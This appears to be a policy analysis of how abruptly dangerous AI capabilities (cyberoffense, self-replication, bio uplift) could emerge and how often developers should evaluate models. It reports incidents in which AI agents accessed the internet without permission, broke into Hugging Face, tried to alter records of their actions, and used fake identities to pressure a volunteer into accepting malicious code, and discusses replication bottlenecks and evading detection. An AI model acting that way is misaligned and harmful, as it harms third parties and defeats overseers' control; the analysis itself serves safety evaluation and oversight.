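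Solar power, nuclear power and AI have all had plenty of money and people, with very different results, so the amount of either does not separate the smooth cases from the lumpy ones. A sudden increase in effort may matter more, but among these cases only the bomb clearly had one. The bomb was also the only case with a physical threshold and a new source of energy, so we can't tell from these cases how much each of the three contributed to the jump.

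New methods produce jumps of very different sizes. Nuclear fission brought thousands of years of progress at once, while reasoning models brought about nine months. Some jumps may not need a new method. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used unusually large amounts of computing power for Claude Mythos Preview. In that case the jump could be temporary, with progress slowing again as computing power returns to its trend.

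The size and number of units seem to affect whether a technology gets cheaper more than whether it does so smoothly. Even this is uncertain, because nuclear plants differ from solar panels in standardisation, time between versions and exposure to regulation as well as size. Steps outside the technology mostly seem to slow progress, as site work did for reactors and laboratory work does for biology.

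Eight cases are very few for testing nine features. If we labelled each case smooth or lumpy and assigned nine yes-or-no features by coin flip, there would be a 48% chance that at least one feature matched the labels, or their exact opposite, in seven or more of the eight cases. The five AI cases also involve many of the same models, so they are not independent. Comparisons within a case are better evidence because they hold the models and the date fixed. When researchers score the same arithmetic answers or the same cyberattacks both ways, scores that count only complete success change more abruptly than scores that give partial credit.

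### Do the parts improve gradually?

There is better evidence that complete attacks and replications arrive abruptly than that component skills improve gradually, although the two are often claimed together.

In cyberoffense, the results on The Last Ones fit the claim, since Mythos Preview led earlier models by more in finished attacks than in completed steps. But models have improved very fast on single tasks too. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them a year later. OpenAI's models also improved abruptly at exploiting newly discovered flaws.

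The replication results contradict the claim more clearly. The odds of complete success jumped between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the odds of completing just one part of the task, getting an answer from a copy that had started, rose almost as sharply.

The chances of success at each step multiply, so the chance of completing the whole task depends mostly on the step least likely to succeed, and it rises about as abruptly as that step improves.

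People can sometimes do the weak step themselves. AI Impacts points out that a new technology rarely has to replace a person all at once. For example, drivers already use computers to find their way, so navigation will not suddenly improve when cars drive themselves. A criminal could likewise take over the step where a model fails, so harm from cyberattacks could begin earlier and grow more gradually than the results of unaided models suggest. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker in Zero Energy.

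This smoothing has limits. AI Impacts adds that a computer can't make a human driver as fast as it is, and an attack that has to wait for a person loses much of the speed that makes AI dangerous. Autonomous replication excludes human help by definition, so it is probably the most likely of the three dangerous capabilities to arrive abruptly.

### The bottlenecks that remain

For cyberoffense, the likely bottlenecks are avoiding detection and breaking into the best-protected systems. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection and solved none of the elite challenges. If the detection bottleneck disappeared, scores for staying hidden would rise well above their current level of about one half, and models would start to succeed against actively defended networks. AISI may be able to observe this because it is adding active defenses to its cyber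 ranges. A first success on an elite challenge would suggest that the bottleneck in breaking into the best-protected systems was weakening.

The main obstacles to replication are finding poorly protected machines with enough computing power and staying on them. A small model that could complete the whole replication sequence on ordinary hardware would remove much of the first obstacle. If copies usually survived long enough to make more than one further copy, that would show the second was gone.

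In biology, the remaining bottleneck is reliable laboratory work by untrained people, along with access to materials. The 2025 trial supplied the materials. Poor advice was part of the problem, and newer models may already give better advice. If they do, a repeat of the trial should show many more people in the AI group starting with suitable choices and a clearly larger share finishing. Remote laboratories that did not check their customers could also weaken this bottleneck, and tests of a model would not detect that.

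### How gradual progress could become dangerous suddenly

Even if every skill improved smoothly, the consequences might still change abruptly. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how good the attacker is compared with the defender, so when the two are closely matched, a small improvement in either can change who usually wins.

Chess ratings show how this works. A player rated $D$ points above the opponent has an expected score of

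$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

A program has to gain about 760 Elo points on its opponent to go from an expected score of 10% to one of 90%. That takes about 15 years at 50 points a year and about a year and a half at 500. In both cases the program goes from usually losing to usually winning, but the change is sudden only if it gains on its opponent quickly.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how quickly cyberoffense could improve. Going from a 10% to a 90% success rate multiplies the odds of success by 81. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the odds roughly tripled on a typical test in about two months. Four such improvements in a row would take a model from 10% to 90% against a fixed target in about eight months. OpenAI's earlier models improved more slowly, and defenders also improve, which lengthens the transition. If both sides improved equally fast, the balance would not change.

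Attackers can also try many times. With 200 independent attempts, a success rate of 0.1% gives an 18% chance of at least one success, and a rate of 2% gives a 98% chance. An evaluator who ran a model with the 2% rate ten times would see no successes in about four tests out of five. A model can therefore become much more dangerous while still appearing to fail almost every time.

AI Impacts has a general objection to thresholds of this kind. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, perhaps until the gun cost nearly a hundred times as much, so buyers would get no sudden bargain. When people expect a reward, they work toward it early, which smooths the gains in value for money. This argument applies to some extent to cyberoffense, where both companies and criminals pay for results. It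 applies much less to replication, which can emerge from ordinary engineering skills without anyone paying for it.

### Whether smaller harms come first

The main reply to the threshold argument is that some defenders are better than others. AI Impacts argues more generally that AI does not overtake everyone at once, because people vary in skill and tasks vary in difficulty. Badly protected networks should fall before well-protected ones, and partly capable models should cause visible trouble that prompts people to adapt.

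*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incident in 2026 involving about 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI. The agents were supposed to work separately on cyber tests. Instead, they coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

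AISI had its own incident, in which agents it had given internet access acted against real people outside their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. By 1 October, it could resume most of the paused tests.

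Visible trouble can prompt real changes. But AISI needed more than a month to respond, even though it is a specialist body that could stop its own tests, and GPT-6 Astra came only about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. Thousands of companies with old software will take longer. The reply works only if people can respond in the time between the first serious harm and the worst one.

Early warning is also weaker outside cyberoffense. A model that can almost replicate itself may harm no one, and a novice who fails to grow a virus causes no outbreak. Chan and colleagues note that defences against cyberattacks could speed up along with the attacks, because both are digital. Viruses spread by themselves, whereas people have to make, transport and administer vaccines. Early warnings from biology are therefore likely to be fewer, and responses slower.

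### AI that speeds up AI research

This assumes the underlying trend stays roughly as it is. AI now does much of the work of developing new AI, which could speed up the trend. Chan and colleagues define an *intelligence explosion* as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

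The most direct evidence on results comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on the analysis. When other companies' models were included, the speed-up was 1.4-fold. If the 80% applied there too, AI would have sped up progress by about a third.

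Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public data are also ambiguous about the shape of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Epoch AI's public index was still close to its straight-line trend in October.

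Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if overall progress has doubled in speed, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Because progress also depends on the growth of computing power, algorithms might have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If experiments and human work matter equally for finding better algorithms, that gain has to be squared, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold because good ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

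The squaring makes the estimate very sensitive to the starting figure. If algorithms were improving only 1.4 times as fast, researchers would be working about twice as fast. Simple measures of output don't give a reliable estimate either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Whether the acceleration will feed on itself is a separate question. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models two ways in which better AI helps research. It can do a larger share of the tasks, and it can do more work per unit of computing power on tasks it already does. With a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed number of researchers, the returns to these two kinds of improvement are

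$$r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}, \qquad r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}.$$

Here $\mu$ is how quickly better AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and $\eta$ is how quickly it raises output per unit of computing power. For research, $\lambda$ is how well extra effort translates into progress, $\beta$ is how fast ideas get harder to find, and $\sigma$ is how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed one. If AI becomes efficient but can't do certain tasks, those tasks hold research back. The same computing power has to cover more tasks if AI can do more of them but is no more efficient.

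Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

If the return is just above one, progress would accelerate too slowly to look like an explosion for a long time. In this model, once AI is advanced enough, the growth rate is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power $r-1$, where $r$ is the smaller return. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore speeds up progress by only 5% if $r$ is 1.07, but by 41% if $r$ is 1.5. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of a similar quantity between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that with such values, progress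 would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if there were no other bottlenecks.

Other bottlenecks are quite possible. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which researchers may need more of as models grow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument for a computing bottleneck suggestive but its evidence shaky. AI Impacts says that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast enough to dominate anything. It said it would take the idea more seriously if quantitative models of the loop predicted very fast growth. Such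 models now exist, though Tadepalli's gives only about even odds of an explosion.

On this evidence, AI is probably already speeding up AI research, but a runaway acceleration is much less certain. Even a moderate acceleration would make dangerous capabilities arrive in larger steps. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, so new generations may not arrive any faster even as the gap in ability between them grows. If new models kept coming out every three months, the 1.6-fold steps in cyber time horizons would become 2.4-fold with progress twice as fast, and over 80-fold with progress ten times as fast. The trend would still be smooth, but anyone testing each new model would see jumps. AISI's *Technical primer* warns that such a speed-up could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and to develop and test protections, although it also gives reasons why progress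 could slow.

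## How often dangerous capabilities should be evaluated

AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to test their models for dangerous capabilities. In 2023 and 2024, the leading ones tied their schedules to measured growth in effective computing power. They have since replaced most of those numerical thresholds with judgement, which is more flexible but harder for outsiders to check.

### Anthropic's triggers

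In 2023 Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". It measured those intervals in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. A new model has $K$ times the effective compute of an older one if it does as well on relevant tasks as the older one would have done with $K$ times as much training compute. For example, a developer that uses twice as much computing power and algorithms that are twice as efficient raises effective compute fourfold.

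Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic first ran quick checks on a new model. It then did a full assessment if the model's effective compute was at least four times that of the last fully assessed model, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. It counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. Ideally, it would finish the full assessment within about a month.

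When progress speeds up, the trigger based on a fourfold rise in effective compute comes sooner, but the six-month limit stays the same. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, and the fourfold trigger would come after less than four months.

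Neither trigger was well suited to a sudden change of method. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so the six-month limit was the main trigger for gains from reinforcement learning. By the rough estimate given earlier, the initial jump to reasoning models was equivalent to only about a threefold increase in training compute, so it would not have reached the fourfold trigger on its own.

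Anthropic's first rules were stricter. Until October 2024 the time limit was three months, and the company aimed to keep a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its models and each danger threshold. It lengthened the limit because testing every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods, which is a good reason. It replaced the buffer with informal forecasts because the science of evaluations was too immature to justify a precise figure. This is a weaker reason, since uncertainty about how fast a model might improve favors a larger buffer.

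Version 3, in February 2026, dropped both triggers. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models and safeguards as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current in early December 2026.

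The rules for models used only inside the company are narrower. Anthropic must publish an analysis of such a model if its risks from sabotage by a misaligned AI or from automated research are significantly greater than those of earlier models. Models that do large-scale research without human help always meet this standard. Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that a model meets the standard. It would not have to publish one for an internal model that had improved greatly only at hacking, and none of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically for cyberoffense.

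SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes two unreleased models more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff were already using the stronger one heavily in August 2026, and Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement, though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month covers this model and lists as one limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

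### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical testing intervals. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies dropped these intervals in 2025.

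Google DeepMind has kept the useful idea of an *alert threshold*, a test score that it expects a model to reach some time before becoming dangerous, so that the company can respond before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can lower the threshold or test more often.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must decide when to run lighter tests during development, for example after a set time or amount of training compute, and must do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They must also add a safety margin for later improvements and for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability. The Code doesn't specify the size of this margin.

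| Rules | Trigger | Interval | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (version 2.2) | Fourfold rise in effective compute | Six months of accumulated improvements | Covered |
| Anthropic, 2026 (version 3.4) | Release of a significantly more capable model | Risk Report every three to six months | Covered if certain risks are significantly higher |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Planned release of a frontier model, or a major change in a model or its use | None fixed | Agents that substantially advance the frontier |
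| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests with alert thresholds | None fixed | Large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Market release, plus points the developer chooses | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Unclear if the model never goes on the market |

### How firm the commitments are

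In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did this in December 2025, before Anthropic published the third version of its framework. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

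Stelling and colleagues criticise the practice of testing only after someone has noticed a jump in capability. They recommend safety margins below each threshold because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They also object to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less, or promises it more vaguely, is less likely to break the law.

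A rule that developers test a model when they judge it to be significantly more capable is also somewhat circular, because they can't know that it is until they have tested it. General benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests of particular dangers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's general index was close to its straight-line trend, even though GPT-6 Astra had made very large gains in hacking the month before. A company that ran its cyber tests only after a surprising general score could have missed those gains.

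### How much can change between tests

The size of the safety margin should depend on how much a model could improve before the next test. If a time horizon doubles every $d$ months, then in $t$ months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}.$$

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks doubles every 8 months, which means it grows by a factor of $2^{6/8} \approx 1.7$ in six months. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which raises the six-month factor to $2^{6/4.7} \approx 2.4$. A developer that had planned its tests around the older estimate would have had too small a margin within three months, even if progress had been smooth.

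Now suppose that the next model is also $j$ months ahead of the trend. The growth since the last test becomes

$$2^{(t+j)/d}.$$

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead on Epoch AI's cyber index. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's faster estimate, a lead of that size could add seven months of growth to a six-month interval. The horizon would then grow $2^{13/4.7} \approx 6.8$-fold in those six months. The table shows the same calculation for other intervals.

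| Time between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 4.7 months, plus a seven-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 16.5 |

A developer needs safety margins as large as these factors. Suppose it wants safeguards in place before a model reaches a horizon of 40 hours, and it tests every six months. On the faster trend without jumps, it should start preparing the safeguards when a model reaches 40/2.4, or about 16.5 hours. If a model scores 16 hours, the developer can expect just under 39 hours at the next test, so it may decide to wait.

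A seven-month jump multiplies the horizon by 2.8 at once. One day after the test, the 16-hour model's successor could therefore have a horizon of 45 hours, and six months of further progress would raise that to about 109 hours. To allow for such a jump, the developer would have to start preparing when a model's horizon reaches 5.9 hours.

The average trend includes past jumps but spreads them evenly over time. Suppose the horizon stays flat for six months and then grows 5.9-fold in the next six. Over the year, that averages out to doubling every 4.7 months. But a margin of 2.4 would be more than enough in the first half of the year and far too small in the second. The margin has to cover the largest plausible step between tests, which cannot be worked out from the average.

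More frequent tests only partly solve this. Testing monthly instead of every six months reduces the necessary margin from 6.8 to 3.3, but even constant testing would leave the 2.8-fold jump. The size of that jump is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Mythos Preview's lead was 3 to 13 months, which implies margins from 3.8 to 16.5 for tests six months apart. $t$ also includes the time spent on testing and building safeguards, so an assessment that takes a month raises the margin of 6.8 to 7.9.

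A wide margin can lead developers to switch on safeguards too early. If no jump comes, going from 5.9 to 40 hours would take 13 months on the faster trend, so a developer that switched on strict safeguards at 5.9 hours would restrict legitimate users for about a year before it needed to. It makes more sense to start building and testing safeguards at 5.9 hours and switch them on when a model gets closer to the threshold.

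If a developer tests every new model before anyone uses it, and the tests work, a jump should not lead to the accidental release of a dangerous model. The margin then mainly gives the developer time to prepare safeguards. Without it, the developer may finish a model with no safeguards ready and have to choose between holding it back and releasing it with weak protection. A reasonable schedule is therefore to test each new model before release or heavy internal use, and to set a maximum time between tests. For cyberoffense, a maximum of about three months seems right, since the horizon grows 1.6-fold in that time on the faster trend.

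### Testing checkpoints as well as finished models

Testing every released model can still miss a jump, because developers keep improving models under the same name. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed an industrial cyber range that the first checkpoint AISI tested could not complete. Developers should therefore also test any checkpoint they plan to share with customers or rely on for their own work.

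Computing is a small part of the cost of evaluating a model. A dozen typical runs by GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range would cost about $5,000. Skilled staff are scarcer than computing power. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and a developer may save many checkpoints in that time.

Developers can run quick automatic tests on every important checkpoint and a full assessment only when the results are unusual. AISI has built a tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. But frequent testing produces false alarms. If each quick test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, testing 50 checkpoints has a 64% chance of producing at least one. The developer then has to repeat the test, or staff will learn to ignore the alarms. Results from pretraining checkpoints are even harder to interpret, because later training can bring out abilities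 that the checkpoints don't yet show.

### Testing the weak step and the full budget

For tasks with many steps, a developer can learn more by testing each step separately. In Palisade's replication experiment, Claude Opus 4 reached the last step in only four of 36 runs, because it usually failed to copy the weights. Evaluators could start some runs with the weights already in place. Each of those runs would test the last step, giving evaluators a much better idea of what would happen once a model learned to copy them.

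The margin should then apply to the current weak step. If a model does every other step well, a low rate of complete success is not very reassuring, and evaluators should test the weak step with every new checkpoint. But this doesn't always give early warning. OpenAI's models barely improved at their weak step before the release that largely overcame it. Testing the weak step also requires evaluators to know the steps, which is difficult in a range like Zero Energy where nobody has planned the route.

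Testing a model with a large token budget can give a rough preview of what later models will be able to do. In the Lyptus study, a fivefold larger budget improved results about as much as ten months of ordinary progress. Results that are expensive today may soon be cheap, so an evaluator who tests only at a typical attacker's budget will get less warning. Testing at several budgets also shows whether success is still rising at the highest one. If it is, the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

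Developers should also retest old models when they find better scaffolds or prompts. Suppose a new model succeeds in 80% of attempts, and its predecessor scored 20% a year ago with an older scaffold. If the predecessor scores 60% with the new scaffold, most of the apparent jump came from the testers' methods. People with access to the old model may also have been able to do more with it than the developer thought. This is especially serious for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Retesting GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy with more time and tokens would help show how much of the contrast with GPT-6 Astra was real. Retesting old models leaves staff less time for new ones, but a few retests of the best recent models would probably be enough.

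### Predicting slow human trials

Trials with people can't keep up with model releases. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating the results for new models from benchmark scores. They define uplift, $U$, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and suggest a formula of the form

$$U \sim \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n,$$

where each $B$ is a benchmark score and each $\beta$ is a weight estimated from past trials. Developers would run new trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a preset level.

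Fitting the formula is difficult because it requires several comparable trials with different models. Using five benchmarks would require more than five trials, and large biology trials are slow and expensive. Anyone who expected uplift to follow benchmark scores would also have been wrong about the 2025 laboratory trial. A weighted sum can't predict a sudden rise in success when better advice removes a bottleneck.

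The method is more likely to work for tasks done entirely on computers, where trials are cheaper and researchers can run more of them. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to check that safe stand-in tasks predict performance on similar tasks. They suggest a modest standard, in which the stand-in would have to account for only a quarter of the variation in results. Such predictions could help a developer decide which model to put through a human trial first, but they are still too weak to replace the trial.

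### When the tests stop working

Testing more often doesn't help if the tests are too easy. A model that scores near 100% might be just above the level the test measures or far beyond it, so a company could test every week and still miss a jump in capability.

Cyber tests become obsolete especially quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". The co-founder of the security firm Armadin said its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

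Evaluators therefore need to build new tests before models master the old ones. If a test takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months will slightly more than double in that time. A test designed to be twice as hard as what today's models can manage would already be too easy by the time it was ready, even without a jump. If models also jumped ahead by seven months' worth of progress, the test would have to be about six times as hard as what they can manage today. Evaluators could build several ranges of increasing difficulty and keep the hardest in reserve, though they would have to pay for tests that every current model fails.

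Realistic tests can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the agents' full ability. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

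Nine of the 10 runs that went wrong used Claude Mythos 5, and they made up about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means, but it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Evaluators therefore need to reassess a test's safety whenever they use it on a much stronger model.

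AISI stopped the affected runs within about an hour of the alert and later paused its highest-risk cyber tests. About nine weeks after the incident, it had improved its security and could resume most testing, but by then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The pause was reasonable, because continuing could have harmed more people. But if developers and governments rely on one institute for the most difficult tests, an accident there can leave them without results when a new model is released. That risk would be lower if at least one other organisation could run such tests.

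### Waiting periods

Developers could also slow down when a test result surprises them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed a limited form of this. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could keep the next increase in effective compute below fourfold until its safeguards were ready.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require a frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would allow time to examine the model properly, reducing the risk that one with undiscovered abilities or faults influences its successor.

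A 60-day wait is long enough for METR's usual measurements, the month Anthropic used to allow for a full assessment, or the 30 days it gives external reviewers of its Risk Reports. Doing all three in a row would take about 70 days, which fits only within a 90-day wait. The 90-day wait would also have covered AISI's nine weeks of repairs. Neither wait would be long enough for a biology trial like the one in 2025, in which the laboratory work alone took eight weeks and the results came out about six months later.

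The developer could keep using its older model during the wait, so the delay to its research depends on how much more useful the new model would be. If the new model would make research a third faster, work that takes 90 days with the old model would take about 68 with the new one, so the wait would delay research by about three weeks. If the new model would triple the speed of research, the same wait would delay it by 60 days. The pressure to shorten the wait or evade the rule would therefore be greatest when AI was speeding up research most, which is also when a careful examination would be most valuable.

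Such a rule would still need a definition of "much stronger", and a developer could avoid the wait by releasing a series of smaller improvements. Measuring the total change since the last full assessment, as Anthropic did with effective compute, would prevent this.

Competition is a harder problem. Anthropic gave it as the reason for weakening its commitments in version 3, arguing that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A law would bind a company's domestic rivals too, but not developers in other countries. In July 2026, frontier models led the best open-weight models in cyberoffense by only four to seven months, so repeated delays of two or three months could use up much of that lead.
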